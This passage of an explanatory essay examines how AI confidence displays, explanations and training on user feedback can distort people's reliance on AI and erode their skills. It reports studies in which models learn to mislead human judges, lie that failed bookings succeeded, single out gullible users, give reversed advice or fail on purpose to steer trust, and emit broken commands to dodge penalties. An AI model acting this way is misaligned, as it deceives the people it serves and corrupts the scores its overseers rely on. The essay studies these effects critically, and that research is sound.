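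The display may also affect users' confidence in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether this confidence moves toward the AI's, which would happen without changing how good their judgment is. If the loan officer saw "95%" on a personal loan and came to feel 95% sure of her own answer too, she would no longer have a reason to prefer the AI's.

### Errors that users do not notice

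The constant display is at least accurate on average, but a calibration score can be wrong even about the average if users decide which of the AI's answers count as right.

Suppose the bank has no independent check, so it asks the loan officer to mark each recommendation right or wrong. The AI makes 175 errors per 1,000 applications, but she notices only 75. She marks the other 925 recommendations as right, and with experience she comes to believe the AI is right 92.5% of the time. Her belief matches the accuracy in the bank's records, so the measured calibration gap is zero. The AI's true accuracy is 82.5%, so the true gap is 10 points.

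Reliance scores based on her marks would be just as misleading. If she overrules the 75 errors she notices and accepts everything else, she will appear never to have accepted wrong advice, but she will have accepted 100 of the 175 wrong recommendations, or 57%. Her final decisions will be scored as 100% accurate when only 90% are correct.

Suppose she used to notice 150 of the errors, and an update to the tool's writing style made 75 of those harder to spot. The AI's accuracy in the bank's records would rise from 85% to 92.5%. Her belief about its accuracy would rise equally, so the measured gap would stay at zero, but the true accuracy of her final decisions would fall from 97.5% to 90%. A manager who saw only the records would think the update had made the AI better.

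*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar pattern in people who checked a model's work. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, though usually a second program, the reward model, rates the answers in place of people. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then had 35 people judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. For the story questions, they tried one reward model specific to the task and one based on general human preferences.

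| | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and better at passing the judges' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was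 easy to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in how the researchers had trained the models (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the stories at all, so it could reward arguments only for how plausible they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The programming task also had truncated problems, but fewer.

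The original researchers defended the missing stories as part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help. They did not repeat the human part of the study or find anything to suggest that its measurements were wrong. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it does show that people can approve far more wrong answers from one model than from another of about the same accuracy.

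*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested persuasion directly with a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model chatted with people taking a quiz for a reward and argued for an answer that the researchers had chosen. It was more persuasive than humans paid to persuade, whether the answer was right or wrong. Quiz accuracy rose when the model argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. The model became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the humans did not, so a short test could overstate its effect on regular users.

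### Deliberately wrong confidence

Making an AI look more reliable than it is can improve decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two periods a painting came from. Participants answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, with roughly calibrated confidence.

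Participants responded to the advice only about half the time. The researchers used nearly 8,000 responses to train two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would react to advice and the other to predict how far they would move their answer. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve the predicted final answers. The best change raised the displayed confidence of all advice, so that even weak advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

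In a new sample of British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the inflated display than with the honest one on paintings, and 1.7 points higher on photographs of cities. The advice on paintings was right about 90% of the time, while people on their own were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. By the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, each extra 10 points of adherence to a 90% accurate AI adds 8 points of accuracy, even if the user cannot tell good advice from bad. The gain should be smaller with a worse adviser, and in the researchers' simulations it fell from 3.1 points with 85% accurate advice to 0.7 points with 75% accurate advice.

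Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts, who might have had good reasons to ignore the advice, or study how people adapt over time.

Inflated confidence was harmful in a later experiment with a less accurate AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but the average confidence it displayed differed.

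| Average confidence shown | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after seeing advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

As in the earlier study, higher displayed confidence made people adopt more advice, but this time too much of the extra advice was wrong. The rate of misuse, meaning adoption of wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident display and 28% with the calibrated one.

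Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one correctly identified the distortion, and the groups' reported trust did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each task. About three-quarters then recognised the problem, but they also came to distrust the AI's predictions and rejected more good advice, so their results did not improve significantly.

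The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A display that inflates the AI's confidence makes people rely on it more, which helps those who under-rely on an AI much more accurate than they are and hurts those who could have overruled it when it was wrong. If the lending tool showed "95%" on every case, a trainee who had been ignoring it could improve from 60% to 82.5% accuracy, but the loan officer would drop to 82.5% from the 92.5% she reaches with the informative display.

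### Explanations chosen for their effect

Explanations should help people detect when an AI is wrong or biased. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation can closely match an AI's predictions and still hide the AI's flaws. They built a model to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. The model used race and gender, which law students had said it should not use, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students wanted it to consider.

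The researchers then generated simplified rules that imitated the model. Because race and gender correlate with other facts about a defendant, rules that omitted them could still reproduce about 98% of the model's predictions. Of the law students who saw the actual model, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it. Of those who saw rules that left out race and gender but included jail terms and missed court dates, 88% would have trusted the model enough to deploy it.

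The percentages are rough because only 41 students took part, split into four groups, but the difference is too large to dismiss. When six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, including how it treated different races, only one trusted it. The students judged whether to deploy the model but did not use it to make bail decisions, so the study measured trust rather than reliance.

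In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) automated this kind of manipulation and measured its effect on decisions. The four tasks were predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting bias in a text, and detecting toxic language in a text. The AI gave a recommendation and an explanation that scored how strongly each feature, such as age or occupation, counted toward one answer or the other.

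Li and Yin collected decisions from 272 people. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. The networks were right between 65% and 79% of the time. Li and Yin then started with an explanation made of random scores and repeatedly adjusted the scores to make the network more likely to predict the decision they wanted, while requiring the scores to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation. The procedure needed no access to the AI itself, so apart from supporting the recommendation, the finished explanation had nothing to do with how the AI had reached its answer.

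In the adversarial version, Li and Yin used explanations designed to bias people, for example toward predicting high incomes for men and low ones for women, or predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. People who saw these explanations made less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary ones from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. The difference was significant for income and reoffending, as measured by the gap between groups in false positives, and for detecting bias in texts, as measured by the gap in false negatives. It was only marginal for toxic language. Li and Yin scored this version on fairness, not on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, so the results don't show whether people also made more mistakes overall.

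The benign version aimed to improve decisions by targeting an answer that combined the AI's recommendation with an independent human judgement, which was generally more accurate than either alone. The altered explanations significantly improved accuracy over the ordinary ones in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic language task, where people were already more than 80% accurate. Li and Yin also charted over-reliance and under-reliance. Because the tasks had only two options, at least one of these rates must fall when accuracy rises on a given set of recommendations.

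In both versions, participants rated the altered explanations about as highly as the ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness and trust. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. This is plausible, but each participant saw only one type of explanation, so those shown altered explanations had no ordinary ones to compare them with. Still, the altered explanations did not look worse to participants, which is enough to make a questionnaire useless as a safeguard.

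The benign result is odd, because people made better decisions with explanations that did not explain the AI. The improvement probably came from the target, because the altered scores carried a second opinion that people followed without knowing it was there. Displaying the second opinion might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this.

Explanations from language models can increase reliance even when nobody optimises them against a model of the user. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions of students' grades and adults' incomes. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their decisions were no more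 accurate.

An exploratory analysis suggests why. Explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. A product team could therefore raise reliance without writing anything manipulative, and a plain account of the AI's reasons might work better.

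*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found a similar problem with confidence. Raters' average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 without an explanation to 3.90 with the fullest one. Yet the fullest explanation also somewhat improved one measure of calibration, how well confidence tracked accuracy.

### Judging a signal by its results

A signal's accuracy about the AI doesn't determine whether it helps users, since an accurate signal can leave their decisions unchanged and a false one can improve them. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) similarly argues that checking a model's calibration is often not enough to understand the risk of over-reliance, and that researchers also need to measure how people behave.

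Measuring behaviour is not enough either if the target is a reliance score. Suppose the lending tool showed "40%" on a random 17.5% of its recommendations and "95%" on the rest, and the loan officer rejected those marked "40%" and accepted the others. Her adherence would be 82.5%, equal to the AI's accuracy, so by Schoeffer and colleagues' measure her over-reliance would fall from 17.5 points to zero. But out of every 1,000 recommendations, she would reject about 144 right ones to avoid 31 wrong ones, and her final accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 71%.

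A better test is whether final decisions improve when scored against a truth that does not come from the user. For the bank, that truth could be repayment records or errors planted by testers, but not the loan officer's own marks. The random display and an update that merely hides errors both fail this test. The inflated confidence in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues passes it, at least for people who know less than the AI.

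The result applies only to the users, the AI and the outcomes in the test. An inflated display that helps trainees could harm experienced loan officers, and it would start to harm the trainees too if the AI became less accurate than they are. Accuracy also doesn't measure every harm. If altered explanations led the bank's staff to wrongly refuse loans to more women and fewer men, the number of right decisions might not change.

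## Whether training or product testing would find these routes

An optimiser can learn to raise a reliance score by changing users, tasks or signals only if the system affects the user, the effect shows up in a later score, and the optimiser attributes that score to the system.

Suppose the bank tests two versions of its lending tool on staff who, like the loan officer, accept every recommendation. Only version A includes a weekly practice exercise on loans to small firms. After a week, both groups rely on the AI 60 points more than they should. After a year, the group with version A still does. The group with version B has lost as much skill as the loan officer did, so accepting everything has become correct and their excess reliance is zero. A week-long test would show no difference between the versions, while a year-long test would favor version B. But if the bank moved staff between versions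 every day, even the year-long test would show no difference, because both versions would have equally skilled users.

### Which set-ups give credit for changing the user

Single-turn training mostly does not find these routes. A person or a reward model scores each reply on its own, so the reply's later effect on the user does not change any score. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tests a form of single-turn training that uses recorded conversations. Another model, such as GPT-3.5, wrote the earlier replies in those conversations, so the assistant being trained cannot have influenced the user it is answering.

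Training over many turns can reward a reply for how it affects the user later in the conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a language model plays the user, and the assistant's reward is its average rating across all turns. If an early reply makes the simulated user easier to please, later ratings rise and training reinforces that reply. This isn't necessarily harmful, and every assistant trained this way also did better than the original model on a separate checklist of what a good answer should contain.

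The simulated user's behavior affects what the assistant can learn. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*, an assistant trained with a sufficiently human-like simulator beat the single-turn version with every simulated user in the tests. An assistant trained with the best of the simulators that only role-played a user did worse than the single-turn version. Training with a simulated user whose skill never fades gives the assistant no incentive to erode that skill.

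| Set-up | Effects on the user that earn credit | Routes within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training on single replies | Only the immediate rating | Signals |
| Training on whole conversations | Those that appear before the conversation ends | Signals and task mix |
| Frequent retraining on live users | Mostly those that appear before feedback is collected | Signals and task mix, and sometimes skill |
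| Product test that keeps users on one version for months | Any that appear before the test ends | All three |

### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem with small learning algorithms. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Their example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

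The paper distinguishes having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would discover that behaviour, and hidden if the learner would not. A short-sighted algorithm can hide an incentive to change users, and a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

The researchers built two simple "unit tests" to find out which learners exploit such an incentive. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness in the next round. A learner fails the test if it predicts just over 0.5, which adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error now, to get a smaller error later.

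The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximise only the current round's points, so it should always defect, and it fails if it cooperates more than half the time. Cooperation counts as failure because it stands for giving up reward now to change the environment, which the designers did not want the learner to do.

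Ordinary learners almost never failed, but failures became common when the researchers added population-based training, especially with large populations and frequent selection. This method runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those that happened to have improved their own future conditions.

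Some learners failed without any selection. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it receives the benefit of that earlier move, and the algorithm wrongly credits the benefit to the current one. Something similar could happen if the bank kept retraining its lending tool on live users. By the time a version had been in use for months, it would have reduced its users' skill, and the resulting good reliance scores would appear to come from its current behaviour.

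In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training did. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not benefit from changing users. Recommendations always influenced users in the simulation by design, so the experiment does not measure how strong that influence is in real life.

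These are toy systems from 2020, but the selection step closely resembles what a product team does when it compares versions and keeps the one that scores best. The team could end up with a version that changes its users even if none of the versions plans ahead.

### Gaming the feedback of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that language models can learn to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users asked for support with personal problems, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, or answers to political questions.

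In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice conversations, the simulated user decided whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoyed it if they did. Users who went ahead gave higher ratings afterwards, so the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. In this case the assistant raised its score by changing what the user did, though the researchers admit this set-up was unrealistic.

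They also tested what happens when few users reward bad behaviour. In the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users gave good ratings to an assistant that encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged only them, while treating the other 98% properly. It did so even when the background information did not describe them as gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored no worse than before training.

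An average reliance score could hide the same pattern. If a few of the bank's staff were easy to talk into the behaviour that scores well, a tool could treat them differently. A manager testing it with a typical user would see nothing wrong.

The users were simulated, which limits what the study can show about real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. They found the same behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama. Lengthening conversations to as many as ten steps did not significantly increase the harm, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. The study therefore shows that a short horizon does not prevent manipulation, but it offers no evidence that training would find routes that work more slowly, such as skill loss.

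Human approval of wrong answers rose much less when Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct than when they used an imperfect reward model. On the story questions, the explanations became generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure. Checking a reliance score against independent outcomes should likewise reduce the reward for misleading signals, but it would not stop an optimiser from changing users' skill or the mix of tasks.

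### Robots that plan around a person's trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that accounts for a person's trust when planning its actions. The robot clears a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass while a person watches and can step in to move any object. It estimates the person's trust from what they do, predicts how each success or failure will change that trust, and plans for the highest total reward. The researchers fitted the predictions to data from 222 people.

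In experiments with real people, the robot never dropped anything, but people who did not yet trust it often stepped in to take the glass. The planner started with the bottles, which people let it handle even when their trust was low, and left the glass until last. People's trust rose to match what the robot could do, and they stepped in for the glass less often than with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. The reduction was 31% in an online experiment with 201 participants and 71% in a test with a physical robot and 20 participants.

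The researchers then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time and allowed it to fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would trust it less and move the glass themselves.

The rewards explain why. In this simulation, the robot earned 0.3 points for succeeding with a bottle and 3 for succeeding with the glass, and lost 9 for breaking the glass. Letting it attempt the glass was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average. Failing with all three bottles gave up at most 0.9 points, so it raised the expected total if it made the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust.

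Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust, and the person does end up relying on the robot more appropriately for the glass, but because of false evidence that the robot is bad at moving bottles. The robot could not speak, so it had no honest way to warn the person.

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), a simulated robot gives people false advice. The robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. Its reward depends only on the person's health and the time taken. The paper compares two assumptions about people who distrust the robot. Under "disuse", they ignore its advice and use their own judgement, while under "reverse psychology", they do the opposite of what it recommends.

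In this simulation, a person's trust is also the probability that they follow the robot's advice. Under reverse psychology, they otherwise do the opposite. If trust is 0.22, honest advice therefore leads to the action the robot wants 22% of the time, and reversed advice leads to it 78% of the time. The planner reversed its advice when trust was low. When trust was near the middle, it could also act to reduce trust further, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as easy to direct as one who obeys. Under disuse the planner never did this, because the robot cannot exploit someone who ignores bad advice.

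To correct the behaviour, the researchers added a reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the first sites and then faded. The table shows the results for people who followed the reverse-psychology pattern, paired with a robot that detected threats accurately. Mission scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | Robot's reward | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Mission only | −798 | 0.60 |
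| 0.67 | Mission and trust gain | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Mission and trust gain | −833 | 0.35 |

With only the mission reward, the robot did better with people who started out distrustful. The trust reward removed most of the false advice with almost no loss in the mission score when trust started high, but it worsened the score considerably when trust started low. The robot could still reverse its advice at the last site, where future trust no longer mattered.

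Both planners already had a model of how people respond, so they did not have to discover that trust could be manipulated. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) came closer to testing whether a system would discover this in training. It describes a robot trained on data from a simulated card game, in which the robot advised a partner whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. When rewarded only for team performance, the robot learned to reverse its advice to a partner who distrusted it. Yu and colleagues also responded by adding trust to the reward. However, the partner was again simulated and tended to go against the robot's advice when trust was low, and nobody has shown that users of AI advice commonly do this.

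### Rewards for reaching a target level of trust

More trust is not always better. For designers who want calibrated trust, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) suggests an alternative in which the robot gains reward when trust moves toward a fixed target and loses reward when trust moves away from it.

Their model of trust keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures, and estimates trust as α/(α + β). Suppose the lending tool used this model with a target of 0.825, which is the AI's true accuracy, and the loan officer's α was 180 and β was 20. As in the 2021 simulation, each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β.

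| | Estimated trust | Distance from target | Trust reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the next recommendation | 180/200 = 0.900 | 0.075 | |
| After a right recommendation | 190/210 = 0.905 | 0.080 | Negative |
| After a wrong recommendation | 180/220 = 0.818 | 0.007 | Positive |

Because her trust is above the target, the tool loses reward for being right and gains it for being wrong. Only failures lower trust in this model, whereas a real tool could instead lower it by telling her that it is unreliable on small firms.

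The paper's method limits the damage. The total reward over a mission depends only on trust at the start and at the end, so a robot cannot collect more by repeatedly lowering trust and rebuilding it. The designer can also cap how much task performance the robot may give up. Within that cap, however, a few deliberate errors could still increase the robot's reward.

Guo, Yang and Shi mention the fixed target only as an example, and they simulated a reward for increasing trust instead. Even with this reward, a large weight on trust made low-trust starting points more valuable than high-trust ones, apparently because they left more trust to gain. An optimiser that could choose its users could then earn more reward by choosing distrustful ones.

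A reliance score can create the same problem, since users can rely on a tool more than is appropriate, just as their trust in it can exceed a target. If the lending tool were rewarded for lowering the loan officer's adherence from 100%, making a few conspicuous mistakes on personal loans might lower it faster than giving an honest warning.

### Products trained on what users do

Companies now train AI systems on the behaviour of real users, and the side effects they report mostly concern which tasks the system takes on. Cursor, which makes coding software, updates its Composer model as often as every five hours using people's responses to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described two ways the model had learned to avoid bad scores.

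Composer has to issue commands to read files or run programs. At first, the company discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

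This is the clearest real example of an optimiser improving a score by changing the mix of tasks. The reward was not a reliance metric, but a lending tool scored only on completed recommendations could learn in the same way to ask for more documents whenever it was likely to be wrong.

Cursor trains its code-completion model, Tab, with a reward closer to reliance. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version in which the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when they reject it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average, so the model should show nothing when *p* is below 25%.

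The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of coding. The rate rose because the model made fewer suggestions that users rejected, which was the aim and spares programmers some interruptions. But the reward depends on whether the user accepts the code, not whether it is right, so someone who read the acceptance rate as a measure of good advice would overestimate the improvement.

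GitHub had a related problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how much of the accepted code stays in the program. In an early round of reinforcement learning, the model padded its suggestions with unnecessary comments.

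In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a reply. In a live test, the version with the strongest Love reward received 28% more hearts than the version without one. The replies became more positive and bubbly, and when the researchers made the reward too strong, the model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The model had learned an easy way to change how people responded, while its helpfulness, as measured by a separate reward model, fell somewhat.

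*LACIE* (2024) comes closest to training a language model directly on appropriate reliance. The model answers questions with known answers, and a second model, the listener, accepts or rejects each answer. Training treats accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. This set-up leaves little room for gaming. The researchers choose the questions, so the model cannot avoid hard ones. They also tell the listener to ignore what it already knows, so the model gains nothing by weakening the listener's knowledge. The remaining option is to change how confident the answers sound, which is the purpose of the training.

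There appears to be no published case of a system that was trained directly on an appropriate-reliance metric and then took one of the three routes. This may be because few systems have been trained that way. Most of the experiments also could not have detected skill loss, because they used simulated users or measured only short-term responses.

### Why skill loss is the hardest route to find

Skill loss is a much harder route for an optimiser to find than a better-scoring signal. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, skill fades gradually as someone delegates tasks. If the loan officer's 25-point decline happened evenly over 1,000 applications, each would account for 0.025 points, far too little to detect amid the normal variation in her results. Training algorithms also commonly discount future rewards. Chen and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step, which makes a reward 1,000 steps away count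 for about 1/23,000 as much as an immediate one.

Han and colleagues report that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than reactions to single replies. They chose Love reactions as a short-term stand-in partly because these were associated with users still being active in their second week. A company that trains on such a stand-in will mostly find ways to improve that short-term measure.

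Some scores get worse before they get better. As the loan officer's accuracy on small firms declines, her excess reliance rises from 60 to 64 points before dropping to zero, so an optimiser that moved in small steps would reverse direction. The gap between final and attainable accuracy shrinks by half a point for every point of accuracy she loses on small firms, so the same optimiser would continue in the same direction. Smooth, stable behaviour is usually desirable in a metric, but here it makes gaming easier.

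Improving the AI may also be easier than changing users. The loan officer's excess reliance would also disappear if the AI's accuracy on small firms rose from 70% to above 90%. A better AI helps the bank make better loans and helps the developer sell to other customers, whereas making users less skilled only raises the score. Cursor's live training produced improvements of this kind, with users keeping 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But developers will not always have an easy way to improve the AI, and an optimiser can use several routes at once.

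| Route | How soon the score responds | What the optimiser needs | Closest evidence that an optimiser found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Within one reply | Ratings or decisions after each reply | Williams and colleagues, with simulated users; Han and colleagues, in a live chatbot |
| Task mix | Within a session | Freedom to decline, delay or redirect tasks | Jackson and colleagues, in a live product |
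| Skill | Usually weeks or months | The same users on the same version for a long time | None |

The times in the table are rough. Liu and colleagues' participants put less effort into fraction problems after about fifteen minutes with an AI, so reduced effort could change a score based on users' first answers within a single session. Training over long conversations might find that effect even if it never found a lasting loss of skill.

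Long product tests are the most likely way for an optimiser to find lasting skill loss. They compare whole versions, so nobody has to work out which of a thousand recommendations caused the loss. But a test has to keep people on one version for long enough, measure reliance at the end, and detect the difference despite other changes in the meantime. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow to several hours as the model takes on longer tasks. That is still far shorter than the three months after which Budzyń and colleagues measured a decline in doctors' performance.

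## When a change in the user counts as gaming

Even if a long product test favoured the version that leaves users less skilled, someone could argue that nothing has gone wrong. People let skills lapse when a dependable tool takes over the work, and a reliance score that rises as they do may accurately reflect the changed situation.

### The dependable-tool objection

Few people who own a calculator can still do long division quickly on paper, and most don't miss it. The loan officer's case can look similar. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to assess an application herself and two minutes to read and accept the AI's recommendation. Over 1,000 applications, accepting every recommendation saves 300 hours, which she could spend helping borrowers who have fallen behind on payments. Using some of that time to keep up her judgement on personal loans would be wasteful, because the AI was better at those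 even before her skill declined. People specialise for the same reason, so a surgeon who has forgotten how to file a tax return hires an accountant.

The objection gets stronger as the AI gets better. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that once AI is much smarter than people, deciding for oneself becomes illogical because it only produces worse outcomes. Krook sees this as a danger, but the premise also supports the metric. If the metric still graded the loan officer by her old skill after her accuracy had fallen to 60%, and she overruled the AI on small firms to score well, the bank would make 50 more errors per 1,000 applications.

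This is a good argument about what she should do today, but it doesn't show that the change behind her higher score was an improvement. Huang and Vishnoi's learner was also right to delegate everything by the end, but still performed worse than at the start. But a training course changes users too, and nobody would call that gaming. The disagreement is about which changes in a user are acceptable.

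### Narrow and broad deskilling

Ibrahim and colleagues explain why calculators are a poor guide to how language models affect users' skills. Getting slower at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are highly reliable, arithmetic is a well-defined skill, and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models could instead cause broad deskilling, a decline across connected abilities such as critical reasoning, writing and judgement. The models are not yet reliably correct in all these areas, so users who lose these abilities can't depend on the models as they depend on calculators. These abilities are also foundational, so someone whose critical thinking fades gets worse at evaluating information in general, even on tasks they do without AI.

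The point about reliability weakens as models improve, which they have done quickly. But people would still need foundational abilities with a much better model, since judging how far to trust it takes critical thinking. In simulations by Park and colleagues, human skill collapses at a lower level of AI capability when the AI covers a wider range of tasks.

Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish over-reliance, which consists of misjudgements in particular cases, from overdependence, which is a pattern of substituting the AI for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A person who hands nearly all their thinking to an AI that is nearly always right is overdependent but rarely over-relies, so they would get an excellent score on a reliance metric.

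A diagnostic aid, such as the colonoscopy system, falls between a calculator and a general assistant that someone uses for most of their thinking. Finding polyps is a narrow skill, but the aid can fail, and a missed polyp can be serious. A criterion for acceptable changes in users should give sensible results for all three tools.

### Performance compared with a life without the AI

One possible criterion compares the user's total performance with what it would have been without ever having had the AI. Calculators easily meet this criterion, but the diagnostic aid may not, since the Polish doctors' detection rate was lower, though not significantly, with the AI than before they had it.

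The criterion rightly distinguishes between people who behave identically. A trainee who would never have exceeded 60% accuracy gains 22.5 percentage points by accepting all the AI's recommendations. The experienced loan officer, who would have stayed at 85%, loses 2.5 points, or 25 right decisions per 1,000 applications. But total performance should also include the 300 hours she saves, or 12 hours per extra error. If an average error costs the bank more than 12 hours of her time are worth, as a bad business loan probably does, the change has made the bank worse off.

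Nobody can make this comparison with much confidence for the general assistant, because without AI the person might have had a different education and job, and most of their thinking is never scored. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a similar baseline in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to define how an AI influences what people want, and they acknowledge that it is hard to establish in practice.

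### Performance when the AI fails or disappears

Another criterion is how well people manage when the AI fails or someone takes it away. It must account for how often failures happen and how much harm they do. Otherwise calculators would fail it, because many people would struggle without one, even though this rarely matters in practice because they have another on their phone. If the lending tool is unavailable for a share *f* of applications, the loan officer's decline from 85% to 60% lowers the bank's accuracy by 25*f* points, which is 0.25 points if *f* is 1% and 2.5 points if it is 10%.

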